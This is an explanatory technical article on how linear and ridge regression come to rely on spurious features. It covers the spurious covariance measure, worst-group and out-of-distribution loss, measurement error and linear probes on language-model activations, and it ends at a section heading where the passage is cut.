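# Reliance on spurious features in high-dimensional regression

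## What is a spurious feature, and how is reliance on it measured?

A spurious feature is a part of a model's input that is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but adds no information about that answer once the rest of the input is known. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) use the example of a boat photographed on blue water. The hull and sail are enough to identify the boat, but because people mostly photograph boats afloat, a model can do well in training by relying on the blue background. Such a model may then fail to recognise a boat in a dry dock. The paper's lay summary describes the opposite error, in which a network mistakes a person swimming in the ocean for a boat because it saw water only behind boats during training.

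Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. It is about the simplest model that can rely on a spurious feature, so its reliance has an exact formula, even with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Core, spurious, irrelevant and accidental

Here, x is the core feature, s is the spurious feature, and y is the label, the number to be predicted. (Bombari and Mondelli use y for the spurious feature and g for the label.) Both x and s are vectors (lists of numbers). In the photograph, x holds the pixels of the boat and s the pixels of the background, and y could be 1 for a boat and 0 for anything else.

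The feature s is spurious when it is correlated with y but independent of y given x, written s ⊥ y | x. The water is correlated with the label only through the boat, so someone who has seen the boat clearly learns nothing more about the label from the background.

Other theoretical work on linear models uses the same condition. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) assumes that the label is independent of the spurious inputs given the core ones. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) goes further and computes s directly from the core features, so s cannot add any information to them.

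A spurious feature differs from an irrelevant one, such as a speck of dust on the lens. The dust is uncorrelated with both x and y, so a model that puts weight on it only adds noise to its predictions. Water is correlated with the label, which is why a model may learn to rely on it.

Statisticians often call chance correlations "spurious" too, but they are a different phenomenon. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 800 independent variables, and then of 6,400, and found the highest sample correlation between one chosen variable and any of the others. A single sample correlation is typically about 1/√60, or 0.13, but the highest among thousands is much larger, and it grows with the number of variables. With 6,400 variables, a combination of just four unrelated ones could correlate strongly with the chosen variable. Such correlations fade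 with more observations. But the correlation between boats and water comes from how people take photographs, so more photographs would only make the estimate of it more precise.

Papers use the word "spurious" differently. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise and biased data selection among the sources of spurious correlations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which studies linear regressions on the internal activations of neural networks, calls certain directions spurious whenever their sample covariance with the target is nonzero, whatever the covariance's source.

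A more consequential disagreement is whether s may help in training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but loses it in deployment. Its models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they are given, so stretching the scale of those values changes the model's inputs but not which algorithm wins. A model with all the inputs explained 85% of the variance on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to inputs that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both.

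Noisy core features also make it harder to distinguish spurious features from useful ones. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built synthetic data in which 100 very noisy core inputs encode the label, and 100 much cleaner inputs encode an attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Their settings imply that the best classifier using only the core inputs is right about 84% of the time, and the best using only the spurious inputs about 90%. The spurious inputs are therefore useful for as long as the correlation lasts, and using them serves the model's training objective.

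Under conditional independence, s adds no information about the target once x is known, so a model that knew the true relationship would not use s, even on the training distribution. Any reliance on s must then come from how the model was fitted, which makes this a clean setting for studying why reliance happens. The assumption is an idealisation, because a real photograph may be foggy, and the water then helps identify the grey shape in the middle.

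A spurious correlation is not always harmful to rely on. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, contrast the statistical meaning of "spurious" (a relationship that is not causal and comes from coincidence or a third variable) with its use in machine learning. They read 65 papers closely and found that very few relied on formal causal definitions. The papers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm. Bell and Wang give the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but one predicts the other reasonably well and will continue to. Under the conditional-independence definition, tide height would likewise be a spurious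 feature for predicting brightness from the moon's phase. That definition identifies redundant inputs, but whether relying on them does harm depends on whether the correlation breaks.

### Linear regression with many inputs

The linear model assumes that the core feature generates the label:

y = xᵀθx* + ε

Here θx* is the vector of true core weights, xᵀθx* is the weighted sum of the core inputs, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x and s. The spurious feature does not appear, so its true weight is zero. The person fitting the model does not know which inputs are spurious and fits weights to all of them:

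f(x, s) = xᵀθ̂x + sᵀθ̂s

The hats mark weights estimated from data. Whatever reliance on s there is must sit in θ̂s.

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the n training examples. With many inputs, it also fits a good deal of noise. A standard correction is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of all squared weights, with core and spurious weights penalised equally. A larger ridge penalty λ favours small weights more strongly, and λ = 0 gives least squares.

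The other quantity needed is the data covariance Σ, the matrix of variances and covariances of all the inputs, which have mean zero throughout. It has four blocks: Σxx for the core inputs, Σss for the spurious inputs, and Σxs and its transpose Σsx for the covariances between the two groups. The data's components along different eigenvectors of Σ are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is small, the corresponding combination of inputs varies little in the data, so the data provide little information about its weight.

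Textbook theory holds the number of inputs fixed and lets the number of examples grow without limit. Sample covariances and least squares estimates then converge to their true values. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls this regime unsuitable for high-dimensional problems and considers it more natural to let both numbers grow together. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) argues that the classical approximation can also be poor for logistic regression, which handles yes-or-no labels, when there are about as many inputs as examples, and that holding the ratio of the two fixed describes the estimates better.

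The classical picture's failure is easiest to see in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If 800 uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1, every true eigenvalue equals 1. But if we estimate the matrix from 2,000 examples, the estimated eigenvalues spread from about 0.14 to about 2.66, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. Each estimated covariance is accurate to about 0.02, but there are about 320,000 of them, and the small errors add up. Exact formulas exist for the high-dimensional regime because these errors combine predictably.

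All the calculations use one example with 400 core inputs, each paired with one spurious input at correlation 0.8. There are no other correlations, and every input is normally distributed with variance 1. Thus Σxx = Σss = I and Σxs = 0.8 I, where I is the identity matrix. The core weight vector θx* has length 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and there are 2,000 training examples, much as in Bombari and Mondelli's simulations with normally distributed data.

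The core inputs then contribute 1 to the variance of the label, and noise contributes 0.25. Knowing a core input leaves its spurious partner with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the two are far from identical. Σ has only two distinct eigenvalues, which are the variance along the sum of an input and its partner (scaled to length 1), 1.8, and the variance along their difference, 0.2. The data therefore give much more information about the combined weight of each pair than about how to divide that weight between core and spurious. All numbers in this example are calculated from the formulas.

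### The spurious covariance C

To measure reliance on s, Bombari and Mondelli break the link between s and x at the input of the model, and check whether the output still follows the label. Take an ordinary example (x, s, y). Keep its s, replace x with an independent draw x′ from the same distribution, and feed the pair (x′, s) to the trained model. The spurious covariance is

C = Cov( f(x′, s), y )

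For photographs, this means replacing the foreground with that of another random photograph and checking whether the model's output still covaries with the label of the *original* picture. Only the background of the original remains, so any remaining covariance comes through the background. Bombari and Mondelli present C as extending to regression the notion that Ye and colleagues define for classes, an association between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. That word is loose, since water does predict boats in the ordinary sense, and the stricter meaning is conditional independence.

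For a linear model C takes a short form. Writing out both sides,

C = Cov( x′ᵀθ̂x + sᵀθ̂s, xᵀθx* + ε )

The term with x′ drops out, because x′ is independent of x and of the noise. The noise drops out too, because it is independent of s. What remains is the covariance between sᵀθ̂s and xᵀθx*:

C = θ̂sᵀ Σsx θx*

The product Σsx θx* is the covariance of each spurious input with the label. So C multiplies the weight on each spurious input by that covariance and adds up the results. It is zero if the model puts no weight on s. It is also zero if s is irrelevant, like the dust on the lens, because Σsx is then zero.

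In the running example the formula becomes C = 0.8 θ̂sᵀθx*. Suppose that training has produced core weights at 80% of their true values, θ̂x = 0.8 θx*, and spurious weights that point in the same direction as θx* but are a quarter of its size, θ̂s = 0.25 θx*. Then C = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. These weights are hypothetical and serve only to try out the different measures. The weights a given fitting method actually produces, and how C depends on λ, are a separate matter.

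### Other ways of measuring reliance

Most research on spurious correlations deals with classification and usually measures reliance by worst-group error, the highest error rate among groups of examples that share both a label and a spurious attribute. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a test case that many later papers reuse. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

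Worst-group error measures harm directly, unlike C, but it can be high for reasons other than reliance on s. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows this for two classes with normally distributed inputs. The error there depends on a spurious term and a core term, and C corresponds only to the first. The spurious term raises the error as the model's weights align with the difference between backgrounds, and the core term lowers it as the weights align with the difference between classes. A model that has learned the core feature badly can therefore have a high worst-group error even if it relies little on the background.

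Worst-group error is harder to define in regression, because a continuous label does not come in groups. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) make groups by dividing the label's range into bins and crossing the bins with the spurious attribute. They call these groups auxiliary partitions. They trained one network to recognise digits and another to estimate the angle of a rotated digit, with background colour as the spurious attribute and the same imbalance in both tasks. The digit classifier failed almost completely or not at all on unusual combinations of digit and colour. The angle model's errors grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the range that was common for its colour, and some combinations with little training data were still easy. Worst-group error in regression therefore depends partly on where the bin boundaries are set, whereas C does not require groups.

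Out-of-distribution loss needs none either. It is the average squared error on data in which x and s come from independent draws, so that a boat is as likely to appear on grass as on water. In the linear model, the part of this loss that exceeds the noise variance σ² is

(θ̂x − θx*)ᵀ Σxx (θ̂x − θx*) + θ̂sᵀ Σss θ̂s

The left term is the excess loss from wrong core weights, and the right term is the excess loss from any weight on s. For the example model, these are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.25² = 0.0625, which add up to 0.1025. Ordinary test data, where x and s are correlated as in training, adds a cross term, 2(θ̂x − θx*)ᵀ Σxs θ̂s. Here it is −0.08, which reduces the excess loss to 0.0225. The weight on s makes up for most of what the core weights lack, so the model would look nearly perfect to someone who only had an ordinary test set.

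Out-of-distribution loss measures how poorly the model would predict for a user if the correlation disappeared, so it arguably matters more than C. But like worst-group error, it is a flawed measure of *reliance* because it mixes the effect of spurious weights with the effect of bad core weights. A model that ignores s and has learned nothing about x has a large out-of-distribution loss and a C of zero.

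Khani and Liang use a stricter measure, called robust error. For each example, they hold the core feature fixed, try every possible value of s, and record the largest squared error (or other chosen loss). The robust error is the average of these values over all examples. If it equals the model's ordinary error, changing s cannot increase the error on any of those examples. This measure suits spurious features with few possible values, such as the identity terms in a comment that a model rates for toxicity.

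With 400 continuous spurious inputs, the robust error becomes very pessimistic. If s can take any value, even the smallest nonzero weight on it makes the robust error infinite, so the length of s has to be limited. A typical s in the running example has length √400 = 20. If every s up to that length is allowed, an adversary can line s up exactly with the specimen model's spurious weights and shift the prediction by 20 × 0.25 = 5, when the standard deviation of the label is only about 1.1. The robust error is then near 30, while the same model's out-of-distribution loss, noise included, is 0.35. The two differ so much because random backgrounds in many dimensions almost never line up with the weights, as the adversary's do. The robust error is the relevant figure if someone is choosing the backgrounds deliberately, and the out-of-distribution loss is relevant if they vary at random.

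### A floor under the out-of-distribution loss

C differs from out-of-distribution loss, but a large C forces that loss up. Bombari and Mondelli prove this using three random variables: y, the label of the ordinary example that supplied s; y′, the label of the fresh draw x′; and f, the model's output on (x′, s), which should predict y′.

Suppose that the labels and the output all have mean zero and variance 1. The covariance of y and y′ is zero, because they come from independent draws. The covariance of y and f is C, by definition. Call the covariance of y′ and f, which is the useful one, r. The covariance matrix of the three is then

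| | y | y′ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | C |
| y′ | 0 | 1 | r |
| f | C | r | 1 |

No covariance matrix can have a negative determinant, since that would give some combination of the variables a negative variance. The determinant here is 1 − C² − r², so r can be at most √(1 − C²). The output has a fixed amount of variance, and what it spends on following the wrong label it cannot spend on following the right one. The out-of-distribution loss is the average of (f − y′)², which multiplies out to 1 + 1 − 2r. Hence

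out-of-distribution loss ≥ 2 − 2√(1 − C²)

The proof does not assume linearity, so the bound also holds for a neural network if its outputs are standardised in the same way.

This lower bound on the loss is weak, however. It is 0.04 at C = 0.2 and 0.27 at C = 0.5, while a model that always predicted the mean would have a loss of 1. Label noise weakens the bound further. In the running example, noise makes up a fifth of the label's variance, so no model can have a standardised loss below 0.2, and the bound exceeds 0.2 only when C is above 0.44.

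The formula also assumes that the model's outputs have variance 1. The example model's outputs on independent draws have variance 0.70, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Linear models have a similar lower bound that requires no assumption about the size of the output. The spurious part of the prediction, sᵀθ̂s, is independent of x′, so all of its variance adds to the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations), that variance is at least C² divided by the variance of xᵀθx*, which is 1 in this example. The excess loss is therefore at least 0.2² = 0.04. The actual excess loss is 0.1025. The bound accounts for less than half of this, partly because wrong core weights contribute 0.04, which C does not measure.

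The bound is best taken as a proof that a large C must have consequences. It doesn't estimate those consequences, and it gives no guarantee when C is small.

### What C leaves out

C is a covariance, so it scales with the model's output. Halving every weight halves C, even though the model's relative reliance on boat and water stays the same. Bombari and Mondelli note that C shrinks as a model's outputs shrink. This matters when comparing models fitted with different ridge penalties, because a heavy penalty shrinks the outputs.

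C also depends only on the component of θ̂s along Σsx θx*, the covariance between the spurious inputs and the label. If a nonzero θ̂s is perpendicular to that vector, C is zero even though the model's predictions change with the background. Contributions to C can also cancel when the weights have the right sign on some spurious inputs and the wrong sign on others.

Moayeri and colleagues use a measure that does count such weights. It is the share of the total squared weight on spurious inputs, and they introduced it to track models trained against an adversary who perturbs the inputs. The table compares it with C on the specimen model and three variations.

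| Weights in the running example | C | Share of squared weight on s | Excess loss, x and s correlated | Excess loss, x and s independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen: 0.8 θx* on x, 0.25 θx* on s | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The same weights, all halved | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| True weights on x, plus a vector of length 0.5 on s, perpendicular to θx* | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All weights zero | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

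Halving the weights halves C but raises the excess loss on independent draws from 0.10 to 0.38, so a lower C does not by itself mean a better model. Dividing C by the standard deviations of the label and the output gives a correlation, which does not change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. The standardised bound above includes this division implicitly.

Omitting the perpendicular weights in the third row is more debatable. They do the same harm whether or not x and s are correlated, and they don't give the model a shortcut to the label. In that respect they resemble weight on the speck of dust, and arguably should not be called reliance on a spurious *correlation*.

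The share of squared weight is also flawed, because it depends on the units of the inputs. Multiplying every spurious input by ten and dividing its weight by ten lowers the specimen model's share from 0.09 to about 0.001 without changing any prediction. C does not change, because the larger covariance exactly offsets the smaller weight.

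## Does ordinary least squares rely on a spurious feature?

When there are more examples than inputs, ordinary least squares gives the spurious feature s an average weight of zero over many training sets. Noise in the labels still leaves some weight on s in any single training set, and the average is no longer zero if the core feature is measured with error.

To see why the average is zero, stack the training inputs in a matrix Z with one row per example, each row holding x followed by s. The labels are Y = Zθ* + ε, where θ* holds the true core weights followed by zeros for s, and ε now holds the noise in all n labels. Least squares gives

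θ̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

The fitted weights equal the true weights plus a term that depends on the labels only through their noise. Since the true weights on s are zero, θ̂s consists entirely of the second term. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, so θ̂s averages to zero, and so does C, which is a weighted sum of the entries of θ̂s. If the labels had no noise, least squares would recover θ* exactly and ignore s, however strongly s correlates with the label. (With fewer examples than inputs, ZᵀZ has no inverse and the argument fails.)

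C could average zero and still be large in individual training sets, positive in some and negative in others. Proposition 4.1 of Bombari and Mondelli rules this out when the number of examples, n, grows faster than the number of inputs. With high probability, C is then at most of order log d/√d, where d measures the number of inputs. The proof writes C as a weighted sum of the label noise, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel. This gives an even smaller bound, of order log d/√n, because n exceeds d.

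The running example has only 2.5 examples per input, so it doesn't closely match the proposition's conditions, but C is still small. With normally distributed inputs, the standard deviation of C across training sets is 0.019, compared with the specimen model's 0.2.

### Why zero C is not zero use of s

C adds up the spurious weights along one direction, and the noise spreads them over 400. To see how much weight there is in total, we need the leftover covariance S = Σss − Σsx Σxx⁻¹ Σxs, which is the covariance of s that remains once x is known. For normally distributed inputs, the covariance of the fitted spurious weights is

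σ² S⁻¹ / (n − p − 1)

where p is the total number of inputs, here 800. In the running example S = 0.36 I, so each spurious weight has a variance of 0.25/(0.36 × 1199), or about 0.0006, and a standard deviation of 0.024. That sounds negligible, but the true core weights are small too. There are 400 of them with a total squared size of 1, so a typical one is 0.05, and a typical spurious weight is about half as large.

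The spurious weights add a total variance of 0.25 × (400/0.36)/1199 = 0.23 to the model's predictions, almost as much as the label noise. Changing the background would therefore change the predictions noticeably, even though the changes have almost no covariance with the original label. With 1,000 examples, the added variance would be 1.4, more than the true signal, while the standard deviation of C would still be only 0.05. With 20,000 examples, the added variance drops to 0.014. Both problems disappear in the regime of Proposition 4.1, so the difference between C and how much the model uses s matters mostly when examples outnumber inputs by a modest factor.

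Label noise puts more weight on s than it would if these 400 extra inputs were uncorrelated with everything, in which case they would add a variance of only 0.08. The excess loss on ordinary test data would be 0.17 in both cases. When x and s become independent, however, the excess loss stays at 0.17 for the model with uncorrelated inputs but rises to 0.46 for the model with the spurious feature. Half of that comes from the weights on s and half from the accompanying errors in the core weights.

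### Large weights in quiet directions

The correlation makes the weights noisier because the data barely determine how to split the weight between a core input and its partner, so noise in a few labels can shift the split either way. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026) gives the general rule that the expected squared error of the least squares weights is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, so a single eigenvalue of 0.00001 contributes 100,000σ².

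In the running example, the true variance is 1.8 along the sum of each pair and 0.2 along the difference, so 90% of the squared error in the weights lies along the differences. This does limited harm on ordinary data, because the differences vary so little that large errors in their weights hardly change the predictions. Sums and differences each contribute 0.083 to the excess loss. If x and s become independent, every direction has variance 1, so the contribution of the differences rises to 0.42 and that of the sums falls to 0.05. Whitening the data first (rescaling it so that every direction has equal variance) doesn't change these results, since least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of its inputs.

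*Pretty Linear Liars* studies the same effect in linear probes, which are regressions on a neural network's activations that researchers use to find out what the network represents and where. A probe may predict well from a direction in the activations that the network never uses. The paper tests for this by intervening on the network.

Its theory treats each principal direction of the activations separately. The least squares weight on a direction is its sample covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction unrelated to the target still has a sample covariance with it of about σv σf/√n by chance, where σv is the standard deviation along the direction and σf is that of the target. Dividing by σv² gives a weight of about σf/(σv√n), which grows without limit as σv shrinks. In the linear model with core and spurious features, the label noise σ replaces σf in this expression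 because the weights on the other directions fit the rest of the label.

The experiments use two networks. One is a small transformer (64 activations wide) trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the probe predicts the probability of each state given the sequence so far. The other is the language model Llama-2-7B, where the probe predicts the birth years of 8,000 named people from 4,096 activations. To test a direction in Llama, the experimenters copied one person's activation along it into the network's processing of another person and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the first person's. In the small network, they shifted the activations towards a chosen set of probabilities and compared the output with the correct output. They also ran distributed alignment search, which directly optimizes for directions where such interventions have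 the most accurate effect.

| Network | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
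| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Least squares had the lowest prediction error on the data used for fitting and the highest intervention error. On Llama, not intervening at all gives an error of 13.7. The table uses the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention error, so the choice of penalty depended on intervention results, although each ridge probe was fitted only to predict.

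For Llama, label noise explains the least squares result very well. A probe fitted on 80% of the prompts had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, 7.6 times as high. In theory, least squares with p normally distributed inputs has an average error of σ²(1 − p/n) on its training data and σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) on new data. With 6,400 examples and 4,096 inputs, the error on new data should be 7.7 times the training error. The covariances also look mostly like chance. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 directions outside that range, but 120 were outside it, so there is some real signal too.

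The small transformer's result is harder to explain. The experimenters fitted its probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise, but a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ still accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. When they held out some sequences, least squares predicted them better than ridge did (an error of 0.0004 against 0.005), so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. The paper does not explain where the small covariance along such directions comes from, but least squares amplifies it whatever the source.

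This is good evidence for the amplification, but it comes from one small network and one language model, and the paper does not measure C. The "spurious" directions in the paper are ones the network does not use, which is different from being redundant given a core feature.

### A core feature measured with error

Label noise makes ordinary least squares put a random weight on the spurious feature s, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the core feature is noisy, s gets a systematic weight that more data does not remove.

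Suppose the model receives x̃ = x + u in place of x, where u is independent noise with variance v in each coordinate. The photographs are now grainy where the boat is and sharp where the water is. Take the running example's structure with a general correlation r, and let a and b be the weights on x̃ and s as multiples of the true core weights. With infinite data, least squares makes the prediction error uncorrelated with both inputs, which requires

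(1 + v)a + rb = 1

ra + b = r

Ordinary least squares puts weight a = (1 − r²)/(1 + v − r²) on the measured core feature and b = rv/(1 + v − r²) on s. With r = 0.8 and v = 0.25, these weights are 0.59 and 0.33. The spurious covariance is C = 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.26, higher than the specimen model's.

The fitting works correctly. The feature s is redundant given x, but the model is fitted to x̃, which measures x with error, and s improves the prediction by providing information about x that x̃ lacks. The best linear model that uses x̃ alone has an excess loss of 0.20. Adding s lowers this to 0.15 as long as x and s stay correlated. If they become independent, the excess loss of the model with s rises to 0.36, while that of the model without s stays at 0.20.

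Statisticians call this problem errors-in-variables. With a single mismeasured input, the textbook result is attenuation, meaning that the fitted slope shrinks towards zero, here to 1/(1 + v) = 0.8 of its true value. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that error in one input also tends to bias the coefficients of the others, and more so as the error grows. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that measurement error only hides effects among common misperceptions. According to *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023), under classical measurement error (independent noise with mean zero), the bias on the other input's coefficient has the same sign as the bias from omitting the mismeasured input, is never larger, and approaches it as the error grows. In the running example, omitting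 x would give s a weight of 0.8 and C a value of 0.64.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4 (the share of the ratings' variance that reflects the actual temperature). Ice cream sales and deaths still had a partial correlation of 0.33, which fell to −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature instead. Over 10,000 repetitions, the false effect was statistically significant 92% of the time when they controlled for the ratings.

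Larger samples make such false findings more common. As the sample grows, the weight on the spurious input converges to a nonzero value while its standard error keeps shrinking, so a test is increasingly likely to detect it. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 25%, instead of the nominal 5%, for 30,000 people with correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which is conventionally considered acceptable. The running example has the same reliability when its measurement noise is v = 0.25.

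They also found that false positives peak at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this peak to the assumption that both inputs are equally unreliable. If only the core feature is mismeasured, the false association rises steadily as its reliability falls, so a very bad measurement is not safer than a mediocre one. This matches the formula for b, which increases with v throughout.

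The effect can be large in real data. Dutch primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track for each pupil at around age twelve, and pupils from poorer or less educated families get lower recommendations than others with the same test scores. Measurement error can produce such a gap without teacher bias, because test scores are a noisy measure of ability and family background correlates with ability. Using data on 148,019 pupils and three methods of correcting for the noise, van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024) found in *Teacher bias or measurement error?* that measurement error explains 35 to 43% of the gap. More than half of the gap remains, so background is not purely a spurious feature here, but a regression on the uncorrected scores would greatly overstate its role.

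The closest link to machine learning is *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019). Khani and Liang assume infinite data and a label that depends only on the core features, and give the model a noisy version of those features plus each person's group. Least squares then puts weight on group membership. With one core feature, that weight is the product of the true core weight, the difference between the group means, and v/(w + v), where v is the variance of the noise and w is the variance of the core feature within groups. The weight is zero if the groups have the same mean, and otherwise grows with the noise. Two people with the same true features but different groups get predictions that differ, on average, by this weight.

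Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school pupils' grades. The weight on group membership rose with the noise wherever the groups had different means, even though real data do not satisfy the theory's assumptions. They suggest measuring the features more than once to estimate the noise and correct for it. In their later work on removing spurious features, they give noisy core features as one reason even the optimal model may need spurious ones.

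If s is as noisy as x, it becomes a less useful stand-in for the core feature. With noise variance v = 0.25 on both, the weights are 0.66 on the core feature and 0.22 on s, and C falls to 0.17. Equal noise on every input changes the covariance in the least squares formula from Σ to Σ + vI. A ridge penalty makes the same change even when the inputs have no noise.

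## How does a ridge penalty create the reliance?

A ridge penalty grows with the squared size of a model's weights, so splitting a weight between two correlated inputs gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. The penalty therefore moves some of the core feature's weight onto the spurious feature s. Label noise also puts weight on s, but in a random direction that averages to zero, while the weight from the penalty lines up with the label and so produces a positive C.

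Suppose that one core input and its spurious partner from the running example, with correlation r = 0.8, have true weights of 1 and 0. Moving an amount δ of weight from the core input to its partner gives weights of 1 − δ and δ, and the sum of squared weights falls by 2δ − 2δ². The prediction changes by δ times the difference between the two inputs. That difference has a variance of 0.4, so the average squared error rises by 0.4δ². With δ = 0.2, the sum of squared weights falls by 0.32 and the error rises by only 0.016. Shrinking only the core weight to get the same 0.32 reduction would raise the error by 0.031, nearly twice as much.

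When δ is very small, δ² is negligible next to δ, so the penalized loss falls overall. Any positive penalty, however light, therefore leads the regression to put some weight on s.

If the two inputs were identical, splitting the weight between them would not reduce accuracy, and ridge regression would split it equally. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) describes this tendency as a drawback, since ridge makes the coefficients of highly correlated variables similar and does not select among them. The paper's goal is to find which terms belong in an equation, so it adds a step that removes terms with small coefficients.

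### The formula for C

With unlimited data, ridge regression would work from the true covariance Σ, and the fitted weights would be (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ*, where θ* again holds the true core weights followed by zeros for s. With n examples it has to work from an estimated covariance, whose many small errors add up. Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli shows that the net effect of these errors on C is the same as that of a heavier penalty. In high dimensions, C is close to

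θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ Ps Σ θ*

where the effective penalty τ is the one positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr( Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ )

The matrix Ps keeps the spurious coordinates of a vector and sets the core ones to zero. Σθ* is the vector of covariances between each input and the label, so PsΣθ* keeps only the covariances of the spurious inputs, Σsxθx*. The rest of the formula, (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ*, is the vector of average fitted weights. The whole expression is therefore the earlier formula C = θ̂sᵀΣsxθx*, with average weights in place of the random fitted ones.

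The trace in the equation for τ is the sum of e/(e + τ) over all eigenvalues e of Σ. Each term lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 for directions with variance far above τ, where the penalty hardly matters, and near 0 for directions with variance far below τ. Statisticians call the sum the effective degrees of freedom, or df, because it is roughly the number of weights the penalty leaves free. The equation then becomes τ = λ/(1 − df/n), so the effective penalty τ is always larger than λ and approaches it as the number of examples n grows.

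The noise variance σ² does not appear in either equation. Noisier labels make the fitted weights more erratic, but at a given λ they do not change the average reliance on s. (They may still lead someone to choose a larger λ.)

### Why the formula holds

A shortcut makes the result plausible. At the minimum of the ridge objective, the penalty on each weight exactly balances what the training errors would gain from a larger weight:

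λθ̂ = (1/n) Zᵀ(Y − Zθ̂)

The model has partly fitted the noise in its own training labels, so its training errors are smaller than its errors on new examples. In high dimensions the ratio is nearly the same for every example, and it equals λ/τ. Substituting λ/τ times the errors on new examples, and ignoring noise, gives

λθ̂ = (λ/τ) Σ(θ* − θ̂)

Cancelling λ and solving for θ̂ gives (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ*, the average weights in the theorem. The effective penalty τ exceeds λ because the penalty is balanced against training errors, which are smaller than the errors on new examples. In the running example at λ = 0.48, the training errors are 80% as large.

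The actual proof relies on a general result by Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*. They compare ridge regression with a much simpler problem, the Gaussian sequence model, in which someone observes the vector Σ^½θ* directly, with independent normal noise in each coordinate. Applying ridge regression with penalty τ to that observation gives the estimate

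(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ^½ (Σ^½θ* + noise)

The weights estimated by ridge regression are a shrunken, noisy version of the true weights. The variance of the noise in each coordinate is the model's expected squared error on new data, divided by n, so it includes both the label noise and the prediction error caused by errors in estimating the other weights.

Han and Xu prove that the real ridge weights behave like this estimate in the following sense. For any function of the weights that never changes by more than the distance the weights move, the value at the real ridge weights is, with high probability, close to the function's average value in the simple problem.

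C is such a function, up to a constant factor, because it is a weighted sum of the entries of θ̂s whose coefficients form a vector, Σsxθx*, of bounded length. Since C is a weighted sum, averaging it removes the zero-mean noise and leaves the formula in Theorem 1.

Han and Xu's result also holds for a range of penalties at once. If someone fits the same training set with many values of λ in that range, the entire curve of C against λ is likely to follow the formula.

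### What the theorem assumes

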